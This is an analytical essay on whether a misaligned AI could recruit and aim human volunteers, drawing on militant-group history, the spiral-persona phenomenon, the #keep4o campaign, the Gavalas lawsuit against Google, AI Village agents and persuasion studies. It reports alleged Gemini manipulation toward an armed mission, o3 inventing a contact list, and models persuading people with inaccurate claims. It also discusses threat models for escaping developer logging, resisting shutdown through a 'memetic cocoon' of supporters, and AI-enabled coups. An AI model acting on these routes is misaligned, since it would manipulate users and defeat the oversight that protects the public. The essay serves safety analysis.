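Lopez thinks the personas usually started the projects. Most of the users did not seem like people who would launch one. People with very different interests ended up writing about the same themes, and some were upset to find that others had published insights they thought were their own, which suggests they had not copied one another. By July, some accounts posted almost nothing that a person had written.

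This evidence is suggestive but fairly weak. Lopez found few transcripts, so she could usually see what a user had posted but not who had suggested it. Nearly all these people were talking to the same model, and copies of one model will produce similar text for similar users without any plan. Many users had also started with a prompt they found online. A few personas rejected the spiral ideas, but Lopez thought these were just echoing their users. She lists heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness, brain injury and an interest in mysticism among the strongest predictors, but she had no comparison group of similar people whose chatbots stayed ordinary.

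The phenomenon was also rare. Lopez puts ChatGPT's audience at 190 million people a day. If she saw 2,000 genuine cases, which is a guess, that would be one daily user in 95,000, though she must have missed people who never posted. A system with that many users can still gain thousands of volunteers even if very few of them respond, and those who do will be unusual.

### Parasites or misguided altruism

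Lopez offers several explanations and thinks more than one may be true. The personas may want what they say they want, such as company, rights and some existence after a chat ends. They may be parasites that spread by feeding their users' false beliefs, by accident or on purpose. The most alarming possibility is a clumsy first step towards takeover, in which AI systems that could not take control themselves make it easier for later ones to do so.

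Two personas conversed in base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. Their users were presumably copying messages they could no longer read. When Lopez decoded them, she found commitments to preserving life and avoiding violence. Other personas had written plans for replacing human civilisation, which struck her as silly. She concludes that most of this is probably accidental parasitism by personas that mean no harm.

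One reader objected to the whole comparison with parasites, arguing that someone who believes a sentient being is in trouble, and that posting strange texts will help it, has an ordinary reason to post them. The reader saw the users as misguided altruists and thought Lopez had left out the most important fact about them, their beliefs. The reader compared her account to describing Christianity as a text that infects people without mentioning that Christians think it is true.

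Lopez agreed that altruism and curiosity motivated many users, but added that the personas had also inflated the users' sense of importance. She didn't think the motive affected whether the relationship was parasitic, since an ant might also feel happy about a fungus taking over its behaviour.

Lopez's reply is reasonable about harm, but the reader has the stronger argument about control. An altruist keeps his own purpose, which is to help somebody, and he will stop once he decides that nobody is there. Lopez reports that users recovered, most often after the persona told them too blatant a lie, whereas the infected ant has no such way to escape.

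*Persona Parasitology*, an essay that builds on Lopez's survey, offers another explanation that doesn't require a scheming AI. It argues that a pattern of text is spreading and that the persona is only a symptom of it. A sincerely kind persona could therefore belong to a pattern that harms its users as it spreads. The essay predicts that different strains will specialise, some in long private relationships and others in rapid posting, and proposes checking in late 2026. If the personas still look much alike by then, selection among them was probably weak.

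A commenter on the essay offers a simpler explanation. Vague spiritual language holds some people's attention, so a model trained to engage its users could learn to produce it and to drift towards it whenever somebody seems receptive. Recruiting people would be a side effect of this habit. This explanation probably accounts for much of what Lopez saw, though it explains less about why so many conversations ended in a project.

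Whatever the cause, the volunteers helped the personas only a little. The messages called for more personas, and users did produce some. But users also flooded unrelated forums, where moderators soon shut them down. The movement hoped to reach future models through their training data, but the users' manifestos led Lopez to recommend that AI companies remove all such material from it.

### The #keep4o campaign

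On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some users mourned the old model as they would a friend or a lover. Others had built it into their work and found the replacement worse. Both groups protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI brought the model back within days.

Researchers who analysed 1,482 social media posts about the change found that people resisted it mainly because they depended on the model for their jobs or had bonded with it as a unique companion. The researchers also concluded that OpenAI had turned separate complaints into a collective protest about rights by not giving users a choice. Most of the protesters were therefore defending their own interests, and they did so as customers normally do, by complaining loudly to the company.

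Lopez considers GPT-4o's role in the same events. She first thought the model had been lucky to inspire a successful campaign, then became less sure that it was luck. She also points out that future models will know the tactic works. That is a fair concern, since accounts of the campaign will probably be in their training data. But what happened in 2025 can be explained without supposing that GPT-4o had a tactic. Customers also protested when Coca-Cola replaced its formula in 1985, and the company restored the old one within three months.

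GPT-4o could talk to its users and had flattered them for months, and flattery makes people attached to its source. But a model that flatters everyone will gain defenders whether or not it tends to protect itself. Evidence that GPT-4o steered its users would have to come from conversations showing that it urged them to campaign before they raised the subject, and that it did so more often than it urged them to do other things.

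The campaign kept the model available for about six months. In February 2026 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Based on Lopez's figure for daily users the previous year, that would be about 190,000 people, many more than most protest movements have. Even in such numbers, volunteers who depend on one company's decision have little power once the company is willing to lose them.

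### The Gavalas lawsuit

On 4 March 2026, Joel Gavalas sued Google and its parent company, Alphabet, over the death of his son Jonathan, a 36-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in October 2025. All claims below about the behavior of Gemini, Google's chatbot, are the family's allegations.

According to CBS News' *Google faces first lawsuit alleging its AI chatbot encouraged a Florida man*, Jonathan Gavalas began using Gemini in August 2025 for help with writing, shopping and travel plans, and within days the conversations resembled a romance. The complaint says Gemini claimed to be conscious and captive and told him he had been chosen to free it. In late September it allegedly sent him to a storage facility near Miami International Airport to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot, and told him to leave no witnesses. The Indian Express' *Gavalas vs Gemini* reports that he drove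 more than 90 minutes to get there, armed. The complaint says the only reason the attack did not happen was that "no truck appeared".

If this account is accurate, the chatbot gave Gavalas the target, place, time and level of force, and he was willing to act. Police would class such an act as closer to directed than inspired. By the family's account, he had doubts and asked Gemini whether they were playing a very realistic game, but it dismissed the question.

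In al-Qaeda's letters, Bin Laden believed that he understood the political situation better than the men on the spot. Here the man on the spot had the better information, because he could see an empty road and the chatbot could not see it at all. When he sent a photograph of a nearby car's number plate, Gemini allegedly replied that it had checked the plate and that the people watching him had followed him home. The complaint therefore describes a great deal of control but no strategy that could have worked, since there was no robot to intercept and attacking a truck could not have freed a chatbot.

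Google expressed sympathy to the family and said it was reviewing the claims. It said that Gemini "is designed not to encourage real-world violence or suggest self-harm" and that its models generally handle such conversations well but are not perfect. It also said that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old* that the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, compared this response to what a company says after giving someone a bad recipe.

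Both descriptions may be true. If so, the same system sent a man on missions and told him to seek help, which is hard to explain if it had a single steady aim. It seems more likely that the model continued whatever story the conversation had reached, and its safety training occasionally interrupted. The complaint doesn't claim that Gemini had a plan either. It blames Google for designing a chatbot that never breaks character and keeps people engaged by making them emotionally dependent, which would mean that any benefit went to Google.

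The family's lawyers chose the excerpts in the complaint. The full conversations would show whether Gavalas or Gemini first introduced the robot, the truck and the federal agents. AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC* records that by April 2026 Google had filed neither an answer nor a motion, and that the court had scheduled its first case management conference for 2 June.

### Volunteers at the AI Village

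There is a much fuller public record of the AI Village, a project in which an organisation called AI Digest gives AI agents real-world goals and lets people watch. An AI agent is a model that can act on a computer by itself. (In the vocabulary of principals and agents these programs were the principals, and the people who helped them were the agents.)

In May 2025 four AI agents set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. They had chosen the goal themselves, with some prodding from the organisers and a suggestion from Twitter. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, OpenAI's o3 began by looking for a venue with a budget that did not exist. Over 26 days the agents sent eight emails to venues in total, and they negotiated with one that turned out to cost $7,500. The organisers eventually told them to pick a public park.

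Then o3 referred to a list of 93 contacts that nobody had made. The other agents recorded the list in their memories as fact and searched for it for four days, although several people told them it did not exist. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025), a Claude-written summary with a warning about inaccuracies, adds that o3 reported technical fingerprints for the missing files.

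The agents asked on Twitter for a person to run the evening. Larissa Schiavo recalls in *PRIMARY HOPE* that she offered the day before the event. She worked with Eleos AI Research, which studies whether AI systems could be conscious or deserve moral consideration, but she says she volunteered mainly out of curiosity. She was also free that evening, didn't mind public speaking, and had a hunch that a friendly precedent for cooperation between people and AI might be useful later.

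When she took a while to answer an email, the agents called her their "PRIMARY HOPE" in their notes and considered sending an urgent follow-up after 17 minutes. She writes that the phrase went straight to her ego, even though she tries hard not to treat AI systems as people and thinks the flattery was probably unintentional. This small example makes Lopez's point about self-importance more convincing because it comes from someone who was on her guard and noticed the effect on herself.

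On 18 June, 23 people (about 25 by other accounts) came to Dolores Park in San Francisco. Schiavo knew most of them, though one person reported flying in from Texas. She read the story aloud, the audience voted on the plot, and when one branch led nowhere the agents repaired it while everyone waited. Afterwards the agents tried to order her a cheese pizza but failed because they had no credit card. A running club picnicking nearby then walked over and offered the group its spare cheese pizzas. People who were there told the agents, correctly, that this was a coincidence. Less careful witnesses could easily have reported it as an example of AI agents getting strangers to do things for them.

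Other visitors were less helpful. Some posted material in the agents' group chat about liberating AI minds, and the agents lost hours to it. These people may well have thought they were acting for the AI systems, but they kept the agents from their only goal.

The clearest case of a self-starting volunteer came from a park clean-up project in February 2026. The agents had picked one park in the Bronx and one in San Francisco. AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!*, another AI-written summary, reports that their formal requests for human helpers got no reply for days. A woman who had come across the project online began promoting it on Tumblr and organising a group. She then cleaned a park in Philadelphia that the agents had not picked. It was the first clean-up the project could document.

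A "wrong" target served the agents' goal nearly as well as a right one, so a stranger's initiative did them no harm. Their own mistakes were more dangerous to the plan. Their documents for the Bronx park gave the address of a different park three miles away, and one agent discovered this only on the second-to-last day of preparations. Thirteen people signed up, ten of them for the Bronx.

### What newer models did better

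In June 2026 AI Digest told a new group of agents to organise an event in San Francisco. It assigned them Schiavo for a week, with $1,000 to spend on their behalf and the right to push back, so this time she was closer to an employee than to a volunteer. According to AI Digest's *Organise an event!* (2026), the agents had a venue and a date on the first day. One agent noticed the wrong street in the address before it reached the flyers. Another went through the plans as an imaginary shy guest who would not ask for help, and found a dead end at one of the activities, out-of-date times on a sign and a broken web page. The agents fixed all of these the same day.

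The evening itself, on 13 June, went less smoothly. One agent took 69 seconds to respond to its opening cue and another missed its turn twice. When a guest held a coat hanger up to the camera, three agents confidently identified it as a knife, a piece of cloth and a blank rectangle. More than 70 people had said they would come, but 15 did, fewer than had attended the much more chaotic event the year before.

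The newer models seem better at checking facts and preparing, though the money and the experienced organiser must account for part of the improvement. They were no better at attracting people, and this was also true when AI Digest repeated a charity fundraiser. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, reports that the agents collected $510, against about $2,000 in 2025, and attributes the drop mainly to fading interest. The organisers had also closed the group chat to outsiders, who had been teasing and helping the agents, and watching had been the main way people came to donate.

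The agents spent much of their effort promoting the fundraiser to other AI systems. On one small blogging site for AI agents, a single Claude model wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. Tekofsky warns that none of this is a controlled comparison, since the first AI-run fundraiser can only happen once. But it suggests that people helped largely because the fundraiser was new and fun to watch, and volunteers of that kind leave when the novelty wears off.

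### Whether any AI had a strategy of its own

None of these cases shows an AI steering volunteers towards a strategy of its own, and no better-documented case seems to have come to light by late 2026. The AI Village agents recruited people for a plan, but AI Digest had set or approved it. The alleged steering of Gavalas did not lead to anything that could have helped Gemini. GPT-4o benefited from its defenders, but there is no sign that it organised them.

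The spiral personas come closest to an AI system with volunteers acting on its behalf, because they seem to have influenced people and their messages included requests that would help them spread. But unlike al-Qaeda, whose leaders knew which affiliates they were failing to control, the personas had no single leader. Each mostly existed within one user's account, and their similarities came from a shared model and from texts that users passed around.

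OpenAI and Google hold the conversations, so they could find out more by checking how often a chatbot proposed a project before the user did, whether its suggestions kept steering very different people in the same direction, and whether it corrected a user whose actions were harming the cause. The last check would be the most telling, because a habit of pleasing people wouldn't explain corrections. It isn't clear how closely the companies examine these conversations. According to AI Law Wiki, the Gavalas complaint lists 38 flags on his account for sensitive queries without any intervention, while CBS News quotes the complaint as saying that no self-harm detection was triggered.

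Public evidence would also tend to miss a competent attempt by an AI system to recruit people. Experiments have found that AI systems can be very persuasive, and private conversations leave no trace on Reddit. That is a reason to look at the conversation logs, but it would be a mistake to treat the lack of evidence as a sign of cunning. The users Lopez identified would have been poor recruits for a system trying to stay hidden, because she found them by reading their posts.

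## Whether a misaligned AI could aim its volunteers

Nobody has documented an AI system steering volunteers towards a strategy of its own, so whether a misaligned AI could do so is still open to argument. The history of militant groups suggests that it couldn't. Leaders can't direct self-starting volunteers because they can't choose them, instruct them about a particular act, watch them or punish them. A misaligned AI that relied on such volunteers would be in the same position, and their acts would not help it, just as Alexander Berkman's attempt to kill Henry Clay Frick in 1892 did not help the striking steelworkers.

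The first premise holds up fairly well, although the four missing levers may not be the whole explanation. Bin Laden could write to commanders in Iraq and Pakistan, but they kept killing people he wanted to spare. An AI might likewise be unable to control its volunteers even if it could contact all of them. The Islamic State's planners did direct some sympathisers for a while, but only by coaching them individually, and people who are coached are no longer acting entirely on their own initiative.

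The second premise is weaker, because a chatbot's admirers often talk to it every day, whereas bin Laden never communicated with most of the people he inspired.

In one respect, though, the AI would be worse off than he was, because the people who answered his call wanted roughly what he wanted. A misaligned AI has, by definition, goals that people would not accept, so it would have to attract volunteers to some other cause, such as rights for AI systems. Their work would serve its real goal only where that goal happened to overlap with the cause. It also couldn't tell them the real reason one act would help more than another. Volunteers who know the real reason for a request can adapt when circumstances change, but those given a false one will probably adapt in the wrong direction.

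### Choosing whom to encourage

A chatbot can learn a lot about its users and answer each one differently, though it does not pick them. In the earlier example of five volunteers, removing the two whose wishes were furthest from the leader's would cut his average loss from 4 to about 0.7. An AI that could recognise those two from talking to them would have a means of control that bin Laden lacked.

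Discouraging volunteers would give a misaligned AI little control over them, because self-starters don't need permission. An army can keep a recruit out of the war by turning him down, but an admirer whom an AI discourages can still act on its behalf. If he believes that its makers are holding it captive, he may decide that they forced it to answer that way. The young man who told Gadahn that most mosques in Pakistan were "mosques of evil" also had an argument for why the leaders' wishes didn't bind him.

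### Persuading people and instructing them

Evidence on instruction comes mainly from experiments on persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compares AI models with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes without knowing whether their partner was human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight paid hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI models still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters, and 8.2 points further than members of the public with no preparation.

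The models' advantage seems to have come from how fast they could write. They replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held a model to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against the AI. The unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, three times as many as the restricted ones, and conversations with more claims changed more minds. Inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. How much participants suspected their partner of making things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false.

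Shapiro points out that an operative who knows her leader has different goals from hers has less reason to believe what he tells her, which makes his messages less useful to him. An AI with hidden aims would have less of this problem if people can't tell when it is misleading them.

The fourth experiment tested whether people would act. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity. A conversation with a canvasser raised the average gift by just under 7 pence compared with a neutral chat, and a conversation with an AI raised it by 21 pence.

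*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) is a separate study of 14,779 British adults in which AI models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to animal welfare. Signing meant entering a name and email address on a separate website. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. Packing in information changed opinions the most, but it was the least effective of eight approaches at getting people to sign.

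The models changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, and increased signing mainly among people who had. Someone who admires an AI is more like the supporters. The AI would only need to get her to act on what she already believes, which the models did well.

Getting people to act is still different from aiming them. These experiments came closest to testing aim when participants chose between two charities, the organisation behind the petition and an alternative. Talking to the AI made participants more likely to favour the organisation behind the petition, by 11.3 points in one experiment and 6.1 in the other. This is much smaller than the effect assumed in the simplified model of contact, where a volunteer who heard from the leader was certain to choose the right target.

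Suppose instead that contact lowers her chance of choosing wrongly, ρ, from 0.3 to 0.2, which is close to the larger of the two effects. If a wrong choice does as much harm as a right one does good, contact is worth 0.6(1 − q), where q is the chance that it exposes the plan, and silence is worth 0.4. Contact is then better than silence only if q is below one third. The limit was 0.6 when contact made her certain to choose correctly.

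The charity figures are only a rough guide, since nobody's freedom or safety depended on the choice. Both research teams paid participants to have the conversation, and both warn that such attention would be hard to get elsewhere. A signature and a £1 gift are also very small commitments. No experiment has measured whether an AI can persuade people to take serious risks on its behalf, and no ethics committee would approve such an experiment.

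### Cheap contact and the risk from logs

In Shapiro's model, a leader sends a message only if its cost, c, is low enough. For al-Qaeda c was high, because Atiyah needed trusted men to carry letters between Iraq and Waziristan. A chatbot needs no couriers, and the user usually starts the conversation. Contact therefore takes almost no effort, and the only remaining part of c is the risk of exposure.

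If talking to the five volunteers halved each one's gap, the average loss would fall from 4 to 1, but only for as long as the effect lasted. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, 5 to 10 months after most of the policy conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI's nor the canvassers' effect on donations was detectable after about four and a half months. If the effect on the volunteers faded as much as the AI's effect on opinions did, the average loss would rise back to about 3.4. An AI would have to keep talking to its volunteers to keep them close to its wishes, and every conversation would add to a record that its developer can read.

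Developers do read some of these records. Al-Sibai's *OpenAI Says It's Scanning Users' ChatGPT Conversations* quotes the company's 2025 announcement that it sends the conversations of users who are planning to harm others to a small review team, which may refer imminent threats to the police. At first OpenAI referred only about 15 to 30 cases a year, and its lawyers resisted investigators who wanted to refer many more, according to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. In one case the company did not report a Texas teenager who had spent hours acting out a shooting at his own school with ChatGPT, which played along.

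That has changed. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reports that the company made more than 200 referrals that quarter. That rate would come to over 800 a year, at least 27 times the earlier figure if both count the same thing. As Rijo notes, the company gave no baseline, so outsiders can't tell what share of dangerous conversations it catches. Anthropic also acts on what users write. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling its chatbot Claude about violent ideas.

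An AI could lose far more than one plan if it were exposed. Other planners carried on after Junaid Hussein died, but a developer that caught its model steering users could search the logs for similar conversations and retrain or withdraw every copy at once. In the simplified model, a leader who would lose four times as much from exposure as he would gain from a good attack could accept a risk of exposure of up to 12%. If the loss were 50 times the gain, the limit would be about 1.2%. If each conversation had a 1% chance of giving the AI away, one conversation would almost reach that limit, and weekly conversations for ten months would carry a cumulative risk of about 35%.

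The reviews that OpenAI has described look for users who threaten violence, so they would not flag a user who merely writes blog posts praising a chatbot. Logging therefore does much more to keep an AI from directing violent volunteers than peaceful ones, unless developers also check what their models are urging people to do. Logging also depends on the developer running the model. Anyone can run an open-weight model, whose files are public, on a private computer, and then no company holds a record of the conversations.

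Volunteers can expose an AI too. Several of the Islamic State's American recruits were talking to informants without knowing it, and a chatbot has no better way to check who is typing. A volunteer who changes his mind can also hand over a complete transcript.

### Watching and punishing from inside a chat window

Economists' models of delegation usually assume that the principal reasons at least as well as the agent, which fits an AI directing people better than people directing an AI. They also tend to assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do. This fits a chatbot poorly, because it knows only what the user tells it and what it can look up. The Gavalas complaint, for example, describes an ambush planned for a truck that never came.

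A chatbot has an advantage over a leader who learns of an attack from the news, because a user may tell it his plans beforehand and report back afterwards. If the AI remembers him, it can use what it has learned when he acts again. But a volunteer who intends to ignore its advice can end the conversation.

A chatbot can't punish volunteers by hurting them physically or dismissing them from an organisation, but its disapproval might be painful to those who are strongly attached to it. The users who campaigned for GPT-4o were attached enough to grieve when they lost it. In Shapiro's model, the more weight an operative gives to later payoffs (δ), the milder the punishment needed to keep her obedient.

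Suppose that having his own way is worth 10 to a volunteer. A user who posts on a chatbot's behalf every day expects to go on doing it, so δ might be 0.95, and a punishment of 0.5 would be enough to make him comply. Somebody planning a single act that will end in prison or death has a δ close to 0, and only a punishment of nearly 10 would stop him. Mild disapproval might therefore control a campaigner but have almost no effect on an attacker. A one-off attacker is always in the position of a volunteer in the second and last round of Shapiro's model, where the leader sends no message because he has no later round in which to punish anyone.

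A campaigner can often get around a chatbot's disapproval by asking again, opening a new conversation or trying another company's model until he gets an answer he likes. Bin Laden's followers could also look for a more agreeable scholar, but that took longer.

### Many copies, impostors and silent admirers

A popular model runs as many copies, and one copy normally can't see what another has told its user. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez found that spiral personas tended to invent their own protocols and doctrines, although they were usually cooperative about each other's. If a persona's doctrine depends on what the user wants to hear, the user is at least partly directing their own efforts.

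Copies of an AI have an advantage over human planners because their shared training may lead them to give similar advice in similar situations without exchanging a message. This shared habit could push thousands of users towards the same sort of target or the same level of force. It couldn't get them all to hold back for a month, because every copy would need the same current information and would have to respond to it in the same way. Timing, which Gandhi also failed to control, would probably be the hardest part of strategic control for an AI to recover.

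Impostors would add to the confusion, because anyone can write a manifesto and say that an AI produced it, and readers have no reliable way to check. Even an honest user may report instructions from one copy of the AI that every other copy would contradict. The Earth Liberation Front had the same trouble in 2002, when somebody issued a threat of violence in its name.

Other admirers would never talk to the AI. They might know it from news reports, other people's posts, or texts that survive after its maker has withdrawn it. Like Awlaki after his death, it could not answer their questions.

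### When goodwill is enough

An AI's inability to aim its volunteers would not be very reassuring if it didn't need to aim them. In the earlier calculation, a leader who gains nearly as much from a badly chosen act as from a well-chosen one has almost no reason to steer volunteers. Steering seems to matter little for winning goodwill, because an AI that wants many people to oppose its shutdown may not care much which people they are.

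In a scenario sometimes called the memetic cocoon (a protective layer of beliefs), an AI is good enough at persuasion to shape opinion on a large scale but can't seize physical infrastructure without a serious risk that people will notice and switch it off. It therefore first builds a broad base of support, perhaps as a religious, political or social movement, and makes itself economically useful. Once shutting it down would hurt or anger too many people, it can pursue its real goals more openly.

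The scenario's originator calls it very uncertain and does not claim it is the most likely path. It needs a long period in which AI can influence people on a large scale but can't do much else, and that period may be short if systems improve quickly. It also works best when only a few actors have such systems. If many had them, somebody would probably try a faster route. The originator scores present conditions on this point at 2 out of 10. Companies would also have to tolerate manipulative behaviour because it kept users engaged.

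The AI would probably need some control over its cocoon as well. The originator of the cocoon idea accepts that a movement of fanatics alone would be easy to discredit, so the AI would want its more moderate supporters to be the visible ones. But leaders of self-starting volunteers can't decide who represents the movement in public. The spiral personas' users lost goodwill by flooding forums unrelated to AI. In the backlash experiments, extreme supporters also nearly always reduced support for their own group.

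The persuasion effects measured so far would also fade unless the AI kept renewing them, though daily chatbot use might do that without any plan. In the GPT-4o campaign, attached users won the model a reprieve, which is roughly the protection the scenario describes, but it lasted only about six months. Users had newer models to turn to, and popularity doesn't give much protection to an AI that its maker can replace so easily.

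### What one violent admirer could cost

An AI that depends on goodwill and tries to avoid shutdown has more to lose from a violent admirer than most human leaders do. Al-Qaeda survived many attacks that bin Laden regretted because no single authority could shut it down. A commercial AI's developer can change or withdraw it within days, and must answer to courts, customers and governments.

A user's violence can lead a developer to tighten its rules even when the user is not acting for an AI. In February 2026 a ChatGPT user allegedly killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Mint reports that the user's descriptions of gun violence had alarmed OpenAI employees months earlier, and that they wanted to alert the police but the company's leaders decided against it. Families of the victims have filed seven lawsuits, and Sam Altman has apologised. OpenAI says it has strengthened its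 procedures and would now refer such an account to the police. Nobody claims that the attacker was acting on ChatGPT's behalf. If the attacker had been, OpenAI would surely have faced more pressure to alter or withdraw the model.

A large number of devoted users makes such an event likely. Suppose an AI has 190,000 of them, about as many as were still choosing GPT-4o each day, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of committing a serious act of violence for it in a given month. The chance that at least one does so within a year is about 90%. This assumes that users act independently, which is doubtful, as it was for human volunteers, but shared anger at a planned shutdown would concentrate the attacks in the month when they would harm the AI most.

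An AI that understood how violent admirers could harm it would have some reason to discourage violence, and perhaps to avoid gathering a following at all, even if it didn't care about the victims. But this depends on the AI planning ahead and having something to lose. If its maker had already decided to retire it, a violent admirer could do it little further harm, and it might as well accept any help. The Islamic State, already under bombardment, seems to have reasoned similarly in 2014.

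### Helpers who are not volunteers

The analogy assumes that the AI needs volunteers. An AI with money could hire people, and employers have most of the means of control that movement leaders lack. The AI Village agents planned their event much better once they had a budget and an assigned organiser, though the newer models also contributed. Hired people can still refuse or go to the police.

Machines could replace people altogether. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, is about human plotters, but part of its argument also applies to a misaligned AI. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers who may refuse to cooperate, which spreads power through a society. AI workers and robots loyal to one person would remove that check. They could make strikes and civil disobedience ineffective, and a ruler could eventually replace his own supporters with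 them. In April 2025 Forethought judged that replacing people this way would require systems far more advanced than any that existed then. If the plotters' own AI were secretly misaligned, it might take power for itself after their coup succeeded.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, works out how long an AI's dependence would protect people. In the model, people and an AI that doesn't care about them divide one unit of resources. The AI's independence, θ (theta), is the fraction of its full output that it could achieve without human labour and infrastructure. People need a share x_h to be as well off as they were before AI, and a share x̄ to keep their labour and institutions going. A division that leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other exists only if

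θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h).

Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands. Then x_h is a quarter, and if x̄ is smaller than that, the limit on θ is 0.75. An AI that could achieve 80% of its output alone would do better by taking everything than by leaving people the quarter they need to keep their old standard of living. If it could achieve all of its output alone, people would keep that standard only if they could destroy more than a quarter of its output in a conflict.

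Mohseni assumes that an AI's independence from people grows with its capability, but accepts that it might not, because new tasks for people may keep appearing. If the assumption is right, the reassurance in the analogy is temporary, because badly aimed volunteers are a problem for an AI only while it needs volunteers. Some people argue that an AI that no longer needs anyone has less reason to harm them. Still, its helpers couldn't count on gratitude, because, as Mohseni notes, a party whose power is rising can't credibly promise to keep today's terms later.

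AI helpers would not remove every agency problem. Copies of one system might have the same goals, but they could still act on bad information, as the AI Village agents did when they relied on a contact list that did not exist. If the helpers were different models, or later versions of the AI, their goals might also differ from its own.

### Which volunteers the analogy fits

The analogy fits best for people who act for an AI without talking to it, or who take instructions from an impostor. The AI has no means of controlling them. If an AI became a public cause, they might make up most of its volunteers, and its own statements would reach them as slowly and unreliably as bin Laden's reached his followers.

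It also fits dangerous, one-off acts fairly well, even when regular users carry them out. Such volunteers have little reason to fear disapproval, the chatbot can't see what they are doing, and their conversations are the ones developers are most likely to read. The Gavalas complaint is the main evidence against this, though the control it alleges would not have benefited the chatbot.

The comparison with a leader in hiding mostly fails for regular users who do small things repeatedly. An AI can answer their questions, learn how the last attempt went and reward them with praise, so it would be more like a campaign manager with a good telephone list. The experiments measured acts of this size, and the reviews companies have described are unlikely to flag them. Many of these acts, such as signatures and friendly posts, are also nearly as useful when volunteers choose badly.

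Aim matters far more when the volunteer is one of a few people who can make a particular decision. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that misaligned systems could influence the people who audit them. An auditor who came to sympathise with a model could do more for it than thousands of people posting online, and would talk to it at length as part of the job. But auditors expect a model to mislead them, their colleagues check their work, and their employer keeps the transcripts. The persuasion experiments provide little evidence about auditors, because the participants didn't know they were talking to an AI and had no reason to suspect that it had aims of its own.
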